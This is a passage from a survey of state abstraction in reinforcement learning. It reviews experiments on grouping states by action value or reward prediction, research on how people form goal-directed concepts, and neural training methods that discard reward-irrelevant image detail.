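Learned values are noisy, so a single run can be misleading. In a toy task with two equally good actions, one run of Q-learning estimated their values at 3.00 and 2.60. Jong and Stone therefore ran the algorithm 25 times and tested statistically whether one action's value was consistently at least as high as another's. A p-value near 0 is evidence against this. For each action, they took the lowest p-value across all values of $Y$ and all other actions. They rejected the hypothesis that $Y$ was irrelevant if this lowest p-value was below 0.05 for every action.

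Testing every set of variables in every state would take too long, so Jong and Stone tested only the states on a few trajectories through the task, then trained a classifier to predict where else the agent could ignore each set. In their slides for the paper, they list four of the abstractions this procedure found in Taxi and judge each one.

| Ignored | Where | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Everywhere, unless the passenger is in the taxi | Good |
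| Taxi's x-coordinate | y = 1, passenger in the taxi, destination Red | Testing or classification error |
| Taxi's y-coordinate | x = 4, passenger in the taxi | Testing or classification error |
| Passenger's location and destination | Squares (1,1) and (1,2) | Task-specific |

Only the first matches a distinction that a person would draw, and two are mistakes. Even a correct test can find regularities specific to one map. With the passenger in the taxi, the destination mattered in every square except four at the bottom middle, where the layout makes north an optimal move for every destination. A person would attribute this to the walls and would not expect it to hold on another map. Such coincidences could do harm because Jong and Stone wanted to reuse abstractions in new worlds, including a randomly generated 10-by-10 Taxi grid.

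They also knew that grouping by best action can stop an agent from learning the best policy, as it did for the corridor robot in the previous section, so they never merged states permanently. Each abstraction applies only within an option, a temporary way of behaving in which the agent ignores the chosen variables. The agent can select the option or an ordinary action, and it learns to avoid options that lower its reward. Once it starts an option, it has a 1% chance of leaving at each step, even where the abstraction still applies. The full state remains available, so a bad abstraction delays the agent but does not permanently erase a concept.

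In a 2023 talk, Stone discussed this method alongside a 2022 method for finding task-independent abstractions in the environment's causal dynamics. These abstractions need not depend on what is optimal for one particular goal.

### Colours and rooms

Abel compared computed groups of states with a human concept in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. In his 11 × 11 version, the agent starts in the bottom-left cell, and the goal is in the far corner of one of the other three rooms, chosen at random for each task. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Abel added a colour variable with four possible values to the state, and a "paint" action that recolours all the cells at random. Colour affects neither movement nor reward.

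His method merges two states if their $Q^*$ values match in at least 90% of the sampled tasks. By his formula, this takes about 300 samples. Since the three goals are equally likely, two states must match for all three to reach 90%. States that differ only in colour always match, because painting wastes one step whatever the current colour. If the match must be exact, cells in different places can merge only if they are equally far from all three corners.

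Abel tried exact matching, approximate matching and a version of approximate matching whose result does not depend on the order in which states are merged. With each of the three, Q-learning earned a higher average total reward over 100 tasks than without grouping. With Delayed Q-learning, a variant that updates its estimates less often, the third version did better still. A person looking for the goal would probably ignore the colour too. But if a designer cared about the colour for some other reason, the grouping would have lost it, as with the state of the vase.

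Abel then removed the colour and the paint action to see how much of the improvement they explained. In a 15 × 15 version, the computed groups reduced about 200 states to about 150 and left learning almost unchanged. The groups averaged only about 1.3 cells each, so most cells must have been alone or in very small groups, and the groups did not match the rooms. "Which room" would still be expressible if no group had cells on both sides of a wall, but small groups do not guarantee that.

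He also wrote an abstraction by hand with exactly one group per room, which he had described as intuitively useful. In the 15 × 15 version, it left learning "devastated". An agent that knows only which room it is in must follow the same rule in every cell of that room. It therefore cannot walk up until it is level with a doorway and then turn right, as it may need to do to leave. People use rooms to plan a route, but they also keep track of where they are within the room. Grouping by room is useful alongside finer groups, but this abstraction used it in place of them.

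A much milder merger can also prevent learning, so a guarantee about the best policy that the groups allow does not ensure that an agent will find it. Abel gives an example with three states in a row, where the agent can move left, move right or stay. Staying earns 0.001 in the first two states and the maximum reward in the third. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first two states have $Q^*$ values within 0.1 of each other, so an approximate abstraction can merge them. The R-Max algorithm then tries left, right and stay in turn. Starting from the first state, it bumps against the end, moves to the second, stays there and moves back, so it never discovers the third. In runs of 250 steps, R-Max with abstraction failed to learn anything close to the best policy.

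### Predicting rewards across tasks

Groups based on optimal values or actions may stop being useful when the goal moves. Lehnert, Littman and Frank, in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared them in 2020 with groups that predict rewards. They call an abstraction reward-maximising if it lets the agent find the best policy for its current task. It is reward-predictive if the group alone gives the same expected rewards as the full state for every sequence of actions:

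$$E[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t]=E[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid\phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t].$$

Bisimulation groups meet this condition.

Their introductory example is a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent earns 1 by moving from the middle column into the right-hand one. A reward-predictive abstraction can group the cells by column, because the actions "right, up, right" earn 0, 0 and 1 from any row of the left-hand column. A reward-maximising abstraction can put all nine cells in one group. Moving right then earns an average of 1/3 and every other action earns nothing, so the agent correctly chooses right, but it cannot predict when the reward will come because it does not know its column.

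If the reward moves to another column and a barrier appears somewhere else, the three column groups still work because cells in the same column remain equivalent. The agent has to relearn where each action leads and what reward it brings, but not the groups. States can remain interchangeable even when the rewards, the transitions and the best policy all change. An agent with a single group, however, cannot find the best policy, because it needs to know its column to choose between left and right.

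Lehnert and colleagues tested all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states, of which 3,025 have exactly three groups. This is only possible in tiny worlds, since even the 25 squares of the Taxi grid can be grouped in about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ ways. The researchers scored each grouping on one randomly chosen task, either by the total reward it allowed or by its error in predicting rewards along random ten-step walks. They then took the best 5% under each score and measured how much reward these groupings allowed on the other tasks.

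They did this for three sets of tasks: variants of the column world, 100 random MDPs built from the same hidden three-group abstraction, and grids with moving goals and walls. In all three, the groupings with the lowest prediction error led to more reward on new tasks, on average, than those with the highest reward on the original task. The grids are the hardest case, because no grouping can merge their cells without losing some information. The advantage remained in the grids but shrank when the groupings had to have exactly three groups.

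In another experiment, an agent faced 20 tasks in a row and could store abstractions for later use. The researchers built each task from one of two hidden abstractions, using one for 75% of the tasks and the other for 25%. They changed what the actions did and where the reward was from task to task. The agent had complete tables of transitions and rewards, so it could score each abstraction exactly. With the reward-predictive score, it stored two abstractions and correctly estimated how often each occurred. With the reward-maximising score, it needed at least four or five to earn the optimal reward. The reward-predictive groups matched the intended structure exactly, but the researchers had built the tasks so that this structure determined the rewards.

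In the next experiment, agents had to learn from experience in two 10 × 10 mazes that were mirror images of each other. In some tasks every cell could be light or dark, and in others the right half could be red, green or blue. These features changed at random and had no effect on navigation. Either way, the agent faced 200 states, numbered 0 to 199, and was not told that two numbers might refer to the same cell. It spent 200 episodes on each of five tasks.

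| Task | Maze | Irrelevant feature | Reward-predictive agent | Reward-maximising agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Light or dark | Learns new groups | Learns new groups |
| 2 | B | Colour | Learns new groups | Learns new groups |
| 3 | A | Light or dark | Reuses groups from task 1 | Reuses groups from task 1 |
| 4 | B | Light or dark | Reuses groups from task 1 | Learns new groups |
| 5 | A | Colour | Reuses groups from task 2 | Learns new groups |

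The reward-predictive agent learned faster whenever it reused its groups. The other agent grouped states with nearly equal action values, and it could reuse its groups only in task 3, which was identical to task 1. Its method would merge the light and dark versions of a cell, which is correct in either maze. But it could also merge different cells whose values happened to be close in maze A, and their values might not be close in maze B.

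In a final example, an agent learned to play scales on a guitar, where the same note can be played at several places on the fretboard. The reward-predictive grouping put all the places that produce a C together, much as a guitarist would. When the scale changed from C–D–E–F–G–A–B to A–B–C–D–E–F–G, the agent played the new one correctly after ten episodes, while an agent that reused its predictions of which states it would visit had not yet learned it. The task accepts the scale in any octave, so the groups do not distinguish a low C from a high one, a difference that would matter to a musician.

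Lehnert and colleagues leave larger state spaces, such as images, to future work, and most of their tasks contain an abstraction that loses nothing. They also point out that reward-predictive groups do not transfer to arbitrary tasks. The column groups still work if the reward moves to another column, but they do not distinguish the top row from the others. If a later task gives a reward for reaching that row, the agent has to return to the nine original cells, so their learning agent always keeps an ungrouped copy of the state alongside its abstractions.

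## Whether people also group things by their value for action

Groups based on action values are certain to express a designer's concept only if states with equal values always have the same label. Whether a concept such as "hazard" or "cup" meets this condition depends partly on how people form concepts. If people group things by what they can gain from acting on them, an agent with similar rewards might form similar groups. Most of the evidence from psychology and philosophy is therefore relevant to whether the groups can express human concepts. One brain-scanning study is also relevant to what researchers can read from a network.

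### Concepts as tools for getting reward

In *Concept Safety* (2015), a series of posts on whether an AI could share human concepts, Kaj Sotala starts with the evolutionary argument that a creature with a fixed set of responses cannot cope with new situations, so it has to learn how to find food and avoid danger. As a very rough approximation, Sotala divides the brain into a reward function, which detects events such as hunger or eating and issues rewards, and a learner, which works out how to get as much reward as possible.

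Such a learner benefits from treating situations alike if an action brings a similar reward in all of them. Suppose an action in state $s_1$ brings a reward, and some action in each of the states $s_2$ to $s_5$ leads to $s_1$. Sotala, who views concepts as tools for getting reward, expects the learner to form one concept covering $s_2$ to $s_5$. This concept should be closer to its concept of $s_1$ than to its concept of a state many steps away. He sees a primitive version of this in a deep Q-network, a neural network that learned to play Atari games and placed game states of similar value close together.

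Sotala's groups are looser than Q\*-irrelevance allows, because they can put $s_2$ and $s_3$ together even though the creature may have to go left from $s_2$ and right from $s_3$. Such states, like the two cells next to the goal in the two-by-two grid, can share a group under Q\*-irrelevance only if the agent also relabels its actions.

Sotala uses a change in the law to show what happens when a new distinction begins to matter. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. Height made little practical difference until the invention of the aeroplane. Air travel would have been almost impossible if every owner could forbid flights, yet a plane high overhead did the owner no harm. The law changed so that owners could no longer forbid such flights. In Sotala's terms, people changed their concept of ownership in the way that gave them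 the most of what they valued.

If people form concepts by grouping things by their value for action, an agent with similar rewards in a similar environment might form similar concepts. But similar rewards are hard to arrange. A person keeps the neighbour's plates separate from the rest because mixing them up leads to an awkward conversation. The dishwashing robot is rewarded only for clean plates, so it has no reason to separate them.

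As a caveat, Sotala notes that people also seem to learn without supervision, picking up regularities in what they perceive without any reward or label. Curiosity also drives them to find concepts that summarise past observations compactly. But he adds that people are curious about different subjects, which suggests that rewards guide even this kind of learning.

One commenter thought this conceded too little. He thought many concepts form simply because neurons that are active together become connected. Something like reward may operate on single neurons, but the resulting concept need not bring any reward to the whole person. Another commenter suggested that the cortex learns mostly without supervision near the senses and relies more on reward closer to the brain's reward circuits. If either is right, people make many distinctions that never brought them reward, and an agent that learns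 from reward alone lacks the process that produced those distinctions.

### States defined by a goal

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, formally define a similar idea. A hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give off heat. On this account, people have the concept "fire" because they want warmth and certain things provide it. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that cups have nothing fundamental in common, and that a thirsty person groups them together because each can be used for drinking.

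The definition starts with an experience, which is a sequence of observations and actions, $h=o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n$. Chance affects what happens, so each way of behaving produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal $g$ ranks these distributions, and $A\succeq_g B$ means that the agent finds $A$ at least as desirable as $B$. If $B\succeq_g A$ also holds, the agent is indifferent between them, written $A\sim_g B$. Putting equally desirable distributions together gives the "telic states", from the Greek word for an end or purpose:

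$$S_g=\Delta(H)/\!\sim_g.$$

Here $\Delta(H)$ is the set of all distributions over finite experiences, and the slash means dividing that set into classes of equally desirable members.

The 2025 paper gives the example of walking to a park by one of six routes. All six belong to one telic state if the walker only wants to reach the park, but if the walker also wants a coffee on the way, they split into a group that passes the café and a group that doesn't.

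In another example, from the 2024 paper, an agent pulls one of two levers repeatedly and wants to reach a certain number of wins. Two policies are equivalent if they have the same expected number of wins. If both levers win equally often, all the agent's policies fall into one telic state, however it divides its pulls. An observer could not tell from the telic state whether the agent favoured the left lever.

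Q\*-irrelevance groups momentary situations, whereas telic states group whole sequences of experience. The goal also doesn't have to be a sum of rewards. A musician may enjoy the way sounds follow from movements. But Amir and colleagues acknowledge that telic states lose information in much the same way as Q\*-irrelevance. The agent acts on an estimate of which telic state its history belongs to, and that estimate leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the goal.

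They illustrate the theory with data from rats. A smell signalled whether each rat should look for sugar water in the left well, the right well or either. One well gave a larger or an earlier drink, and this changed between blocks of trials. The researchers scored each rat's experience by a weighted sum of three differences: large against small drinks, short against long delays, and right against left choices. They found the weights that gave each rat's behaviour the highest score. The weights for amount and delay, but not for side, were significantly larger in real rats than in simulated rats that chose at random.

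This is weak evidence about how rats group their experiences, because the researchers chose the three differences themselves and the result mainly confirms that rats prefer larger and earlier drinks. They also found a more relevant correlation between reaction times and telic state, but they report it for only one rat.

In the 2025 paper, Amir and colleagues make a more specific prediction, which they call speculative. Two hand movements towards the same button should produce different activity in the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement. At higher, more conceptual levels, the activity should become more alike, because both movements serve the same goal. The brain would then still represent a difference that doesn't matter to the goal, but only at an early stage.

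### What people leave out of a plan

Experiments on planning test more directly whether people ignore what doesn't affect the outcome. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use the term "construal" for a simplified version of a task that includes only some of its causes and effects. Someone moving a coffee table might leave the couch out of their construal, make a plan that would work if the couch weren't there, and then back into it.

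A construal $c$ is therefore worth what its plan achieves in the real task, minus the cost of keeping it in mind:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|.$$

VOR stands for "value of representation". $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is the total reward this plan earns in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of causes and effects in the construal.

The participants moved a blue dot through a maze to a goal. Each maze had the same black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles in a new arrangement. The researchers' model subtracted 1 point for every move and 1 point for every obstacle the planner included. If a planner leaves out an obstacle and then runs into it, the wasted moves lose far more than the 1 point saved. Including an obstacle that the plan would have avoided anyway loses a point for no benefit. The researchers used these calculations to work out how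 likely an ideal planner would be to include each obstacle.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.133 for each standard-deviation increase in the model's probability. The relationship held when the obstacles disappeared before the first move, and when the researchers asked about awareness after planning but before participants moved.

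To test whether people simply remember whatever lies near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but important for choosing it. After each maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned. One group of 88 people looked at the same mazes for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. Another group of 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers adjusted for the control groups' answers, so planning had an effect of its own. For confidence, however, the model's coefficient fell from 0.104 to 0.039, which suggests that looking and moving explain much of the pattern.

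In another version of the experiment, the obstacles were hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to uncover obstacles that were important according to the model, and they looked at them for longer. The researchers also compared the model with ten other explanations, including distance from the path and several theories of how people search for a plan. On each of the nine measures, leaving out their model worsened the fit the most or second most.

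These results are good evidence that people attend to details according to how useful they are for the current goal. They are weaker evidence about people's concepts, because a participant who ignored an obstacle still knew what an obstacle was and could attend to the same shape in the next maze. Awareness also varied by degree from one obstacle to another, whereas a state abstraction either separates two states or merges them.

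The results also don't show how people find a good construal. The researchers' program tried all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles and solved the maze for each, which is far more work than solving it once with every obstacle included. Ho and colleagues say they don't mean this procedure to describe human thought. People may rely on habits and categories they already have, which may not fit their present goals.

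### Divisions that outlast their purpose

Sara Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that such habits are part of what people value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha explicitly rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. But she still counts days from sunset, and she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might choose a different lunch.

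Aronowitz calls this division of possibilities a state space and considers two explanations of it. The first is that the state space merely reflects a person's values, which lie in the reward. She accepts this for some artificial agents. For example, engineers building an agent to walk through hedge mazes can fix its reward first, then use the formula from Ho and colleagues to choose the state space with the highest value of representation. The state space then contains no information about the agent's goals that wasn't already in the reward.

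She thinks people are different, because how they divide things up depends on more than their current rewards. For example, people largely agree on where one event ends and the next begins, even though they want different things. Language also affects where people draw these divisions. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, while German speakers can describe the whole movement with one verb. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it at a change of direction.

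People also have a practical reason to keep old divisions. If they built a new state space whenever their values changed, they would have to translate everything they had learned into new categories. This would take a lot of work, which would be wasted if the old values returned. Aronowitz concludes that the state space is part of how people value things, alongside explicit reward.

The evidence supports Aronowitz's claim about causes better than her conclusion about values. The language experiment shows that something other than current reward affects how people divide up a video, but when they press a key reveals little about what they care about. Masha is an invented case, and Aronowitz says she knows of no attempt to test whether past values survive in present state spaces. Sotala's account could also partly explain Masha's case, since separating meat and dairy once brought her approval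 and people can come to value such things for their own sake.

Even the weaker claim matters for an agent's designers. Suppose Masha builds a robot to plan her meals and rewards it for taste and low cost, which are the things she would say she wants. She leaves the distinction between meat and dairy out of the reward because she no longer believes in it. If a meat dish and a dairy dish taste equally good and cost the same, the robot can treat them as equivalent, and its menus may then strike her as oddly organised.

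### Arcade games in the brain scanner

If people do group situations by their value for action, activity in a network that learned from reward should resemble brain activity in someone doing the same task. Cross, Cockburn and colleagues tested this in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021) with three Atari games: Pong, the driving game Enduro and the shooting game Space Invaders. Six people each played for four and a half hours in a brain scanner. The researchers then fed the same screen images to deep Q-networks that had learned the games without any human data.

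A linear classifier applied to the networks' internal activity correctly identified whether a player was moving left or right 84.3% of the time in Enduro, 75.0% in Pong and 67.9% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing. The activity also predicted the scanner's readings in many parts of the brain, especially along the pathway from the visual areas to the parietal cortex, which helps to guide movement.

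Any detailed description of the screen might predict some brain activity, so comparing the network with other models is more informative. These included an autoencoder, which learns without rewards by compressing and reconstructing images, and a deep Q-network trained on a different game. The network trained on the game participants played predicted brain activity better than either of them in all participants but one. The autoencoder still explained some activity that this network did not, which fits Sotala's caveat that reward shapes only part of what people learn.

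In Pong, the researchers checked for specific human concepts by labelling each image with the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. They then tested whether moments with similar labels also had similar representations in the network. The correlations were 0.53 and 0.55 for the network's last two internal layers, compared with 0.058 for the raw pixels. The players' brain activity was also significantly correlated with the labels. So the network's later layers and the players' brains both carried information about objects that a person would name when explaining the game.

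But those objects determine the score, so an agent cannot play Pong well without tracking them. Details that have no effect on play are a harder case. Cross and colleagues report that both the brain and the network "strip away information about task-irrelevant sensory features", which agrees with the prediction that such differences fade at higher levels of processing. The players may still have the corresponding concepts, since a person can stop attending to the colour of the other cars during a race and still know what colour is. Cross's doctoral thesis, which includes this study, also describes the network's features as "highly complex and inscrutable", so similar geometry doesn't mean that each feature corresponds to a human concept.

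More recent studies have used newer agents. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* compares three deep Q-networks, which differ in design and training, with the brain activity of people playing arcade games. It again finds similarities, including parallels to the brain's processing of information in stages, whereas Cross and colleagues found no clear sequence of this kind in Pong or Enduro. *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* reports better predictions of what people do in such tasks. In both studies, the player and the network share a fixed game objective, which is the situation most favourable to a match.

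### Concepts supplied by the world

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives another reason to expect a match, even without shared rewards. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts available, and that very different learners will arrive at the same ones. Trees, for instance, have many properties that occur together, so a learner that groups things by their properties is likely to group trees together.

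Under this hypothesis, values still determine which of the available concepts a learner uses. An alien who cared about nothing on the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree, just like an alien who had never observed the Earth. But it would not form a concept that was almost but not quite "tree". If the hypothesis is right, researchers could define human concepts precisely without first modeling human values in detail.

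One critic doubts that concepts are so clearly separated. Suppose a program has to reproduce a picture of a dog with only 100 colours. The best 100 colours change slightly with the dog, the camera's position and the way the program measures errors. Concepts might shift in the same way with a learner's values and senses. A defender of the hypothesis replies that these changes are slight. If data fall into six clear clusters, one method might find all six and another might merge them into two or three, but no method produces a smooth range of groupings in between.

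Sotala had discussed a related idea in 2015, that for a given task and kind of data there is one best way to organise the data. In the comments, Jacob Cannell argued that this must be true, though the same solution could be encoded in different ways. As evidence of convergence, he said that the brain's first visual area and most artificial vision systems both learn filters that respond to edges and stripes. Sotala answered that people and machines would end up with the same concepts only if two further conditions held. First, the same organisation must be best for both brain cells and digital computers, which he thought unlikely to be literally true. Second, the brain must have evolved to come close to that organisation, which he considered plausible for combining sight and touch but not for abstract mathematics.

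Cannell's argument also assumes that both learners optimise the same thing. Edges are useful for almost any visual task, so agreement about them is weak evidence that learners would also agree on concepts that serve only some purposes.

Sotala later argued, in reply to the natural abstraction hypothesis, that concepts depend on the task and even on the available tools. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a third island, besides their origin and destination, and follow its position relative to the stars as they sail. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this, and some supposed that the third island was an emergency refuge, although it need not exist. The navigators found it extremely difficult to read maps drawn as if from above.

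The example is awkward for a strong version of natural abstraction, because both groups know the same sea and stars but their concepts differ. It is also awkward for Sotala's own argument, because traditional and modern navigators both want to reach the next island. Giving an agent a human's reward may not be enough to give it human concepts if it has different senses and ways of acting.

Defenders of natural abstraction can answer that legal and technical definitions are only rough descriptions of a natural concept. They see the change in landownership as the repair of a bad definition. This answer works better for trees than for ownership. The blue rim on a plate is a visible regularity that many learners could discover, but nothing in the plate's material makes the plate the neighbour's.

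### When a distinction no longer earns anything

The accounts lead to different predictions about a distinction that doesn't affect reward. Suppose the neighbour moves away and leaves the blue-rimmed plates behind. A person who used to keep those plates separate no longer has a reason to, and the robot's reward never depended on doing so.

| Account | The person | The robot, trained only to produce clean plates |
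|---|---|---|
| Concepts as tools for reward (Sotala) | Gradually stops separating the plates, unless doing so has become rewarding in itself | Has no concept for the rim, unless it also learns without supervision |
| States defined by goals (Amir and colleagues) | Puts all clean plates in one state as soon as the goal changes, though the eyes still register the rim | Puts all clean plates in one state |
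| State spaces as part of valuing (Aronowitz) | May go on sorting the plates by owner when planning | Leaves out the rim if its state space comes from its reward |
| Natural abstraction | Can still see the blue-rimmed plates as a kind, but may not use the concept | May ignore the rim, but could readily learn the concept if it began to matter |

None of these accounts implies that a robot that learns from reward alone would represent the rim, but they suggest different remedies. If Sotala is right, the designers should bring the robot's rewards closer to their own. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, it may be enough to also train the robot to predict what its camera will see. It would then represent the blue rim, though perhaps not the neighbour's ownership. Aronowitz's argument suggests a difficulty with the first remedy, because designers who don't realise that they still draw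 a distinction may leave it out of the reward.

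## Training methods that discard what does not affect reward

In the small worlds described earlier, the agent received its state as a few variables. A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixel values, many of which are irrelevant to its task. Since about 2020, researchers have developed ways to train neural networks to leave such detail out of their representations. Some of their experiments use probes to test which distinctions can still be read from a representation. Others reuse a representation for a new task to test whether an agent can still act on what the representation contains.

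### Distances that match rewards

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned bisimulation into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each camera image $s$ into a list of numbers $z=\phi(s)$, which is the representation. Another part, $\hat P$, takes a representation and an action and predicts the next representation. The encoder learns from pairs of remembered moments, $i$ and $j$, by minimising the loss

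$$J(\phi)=\Bigl(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\bigl(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\bigr)\Bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the current distance between the two representations, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The other two terms form the target for that distance, which is the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next representations. $W_2$ is a form of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute here because the predictions are Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The bars mean that training holds the target fixed while it adjusts the encoder.

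For example, suppose two states have rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, their predicted next representations are 1 apart, and the discount factor is 0.9. The target distance is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If the states' current representations are 2 apart, the loss is (2 − 1.1)² = 0.81, and training moves them closer together.

Repeating this removes the background. Suppose two images show a robot in the same pose in front of different videos, and the encoder places them 1 apart only because of the videos. The rewards are equal, so if the predicted next representations are also 1 apart, the target is 0.9. Once the distance has fallen to 0.9, the next target is 0.81, and after 50 rounds the distance is about 0.005. But if two situations keep earning rewards that differ by 0.2, their distance settles at 2, because 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.

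Zhang and colleagues combined this loss with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and also trained the encoder on the errors in SAC's value estimates. They tested the method on simulated robot movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles and natural videos. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. DBC scored about the same with the circles as with plain backgrounds, while the other methods' scores began to fall. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than the others.

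On a simulated highway, agents trained with DBC for 100,000 steps drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC alone and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next representation. However, DeepMDP's crashes were milder, and each method had only three training runs.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the driving agent's representations and found that images with an obstacle on the right lay close together, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. They describe these differences between obstacles as irrelevant to the task. The reward penalizes collisions in proportion to their force, so the penalties for hitting a wall and hitting a car differ only if the force does. The designers of a real car would also care whether the obstacle had people in it.

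### Learning from several earlier tasks

DBC learns what to keep from a single task's reward. In *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022) instead trained encoders on recorded experience from several tasks. The tasks share one encoder, but each has its own output layers. Depending on the version of the method, these layers predict future reward, choose rewarding actions, match bisimulation distances as in DBC, or copy the recorded actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained an agent to use it for a new task. In one experiment, the encoder learned from recordings of a simulated walker standing and walking forwards and backwards in front of random videos, and the new task was to run.

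They compared these encoders with unsupervised ones, which learned from images without information about the tasks. Some reconstructed the current image, some predicted later images, and others matched images from the same recording.

The researchers then trained two kinds of probe on the walker representations. One predicted the state of the walker's joints, and the other identified which video was playing in the background. Probes on the task-trained encoders predicted the joints more accurately than probes on the unsupervised encoders, but they identified the video less accurately, while those on the unsupervised encoders identified it perfectly. This is direct evidence that training on tasks can make an unrewarded distinction harder to recover from the representation. Some trace of the video may have remained, since the lower accuracy could still have been above chance.

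Across four environments, including driving and the shooting game Doom, agents with task-trained encoders learned new tasks up to twice as fast as those with unsupervised encoders. But encoders trained to predict future reward or match bisimulation distances sometimes did worse than those trained to choose or copy actions. Yamada and colleagues explain that a network may predict reward without representing everything that matters for the task. Their reward-predicting version also used a discount factor of 0.4, so a reward five steps ahead counted for about 1% of its value.

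*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the same problem. If a humanoid robot earns reward for moving forward, the motion of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward. But the robot may need to know the position of its whole body to choose its next movement. Training on reward prediction can therefore lose information the robot needs even for its current task.

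### Splitting the image in two

Reconstruction has the opposite problem of preserving too much. Fu and colleagues demonstrated this with Dreamer, an agent that learns to reconstruct images and to predict rewards and future states. They trained half-size, normal and double-size versions of the agent to make a simulated cheetah run. Size made little difference when the background was plain. The agent did much worse when the background was a video, but larger versions did better. Since the running task hadn't changed, they concluded that the background was using up much of the network's capacity.

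Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) divides Dreamer's world model into a task model and a distractor model. The task model must predict the reward. A separate predictor estimates the reward from the distractor model's features, and training changes those features to make its predictions inaccurate. In a test of the trained model, this predictor did about as badly as one that always predicts the average reward.

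Both models also have to reconstruct the image together. Each draws a complete picture, $\hat o^+$ for the task model and $\hat o^-$ for the distractor model. A mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1 then decides how much each picture contributes to each pixel:

$$\hat o=M\odot\hat o^+ +(1-M)\odot\hat o^-.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The distractor model is also trained to reconstruct the whole image by itself, because otherwise it could encode nothing and the task model could do all the reconstruction. The agent chooses its actions using only the task model.

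The table shows average scores out of 1,000. The training videos showed people driving cars, and the new videos showed people walking dogs.

| Task | Dreamer, training videos | TIA, training videos | Dreamer, new videos | TIA, new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 | 596 | 186 | 629 |
| Walker Run | 520 | 625 | 531 | 645 |
| Cheetah Run | 326 | 557 | 313 | 557 |

TIA had the higher average every time, but scores varied widely between training runs. Fu and colleagues tested the differences with the training videos for statistical significance, and only Hopper Stand had a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, at 0.014. Walker Run and Cheetah Run were just above it. TIA also didn't recover all of the score lost to the videos, since Dreamer scored 728 on Walker Run and 876 on Cheetah Run with plain backgrounds.

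The split can go wrong in two ways. If the distractor model captures the whole image, including the robot, the agent behaves almost randomly. If the task model captures the whole image, TIA works just like Dreamer. The researchers had to tune the balance between the two models separately for different robots.

TIA could keep an unrewarded concept in its distractor model. If the dishwashing robot were trained with TIA, the blue rim on the neighbour's plates might end up there. A probe might be able to detect the rim in that model, but the robot could not act on it, because its policy receives nothing from the distractor model.

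### When most rewards are equal

DBC removes backgrounds by shrinking distances, and only differences in reward keep other states apart. This causes trouble when rewards are sparse, meaning that almost all of them are zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved a limit on the distances that DBC aims for. With DBC's weights, it is

$$d_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{i,j}|r_i-r_j|,$$

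where $r_i$ is the immediate reward that the agent expects in state $i$ under its current policy. To see why, let $R$ be the largest difference in reward. The distance between two distributions over next states cannot exceed $d_{\max}$, so no target can exceed $R+\gamma d_{\max}$. The largest distance must itself meet this limit, so $d_{\max}\le R+\gamma d_{\max}$, which rearranges to the result. If all the rewards are equal, $R$ is 0 and every state belongs at the same point.

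They also showed that, with deterministic transitions and a stable pattern of visits to states, the average distance between states is exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference in reward. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent earns a reward of 1 in half the states it visits and nothing in the rest. Two states drawn at random then differ in reward by 0.5 on average, so their average distance is 5. If the agent earns the reward in only one state in a hundred, the average difference is about 0.02 and the average distance is about 0.2.

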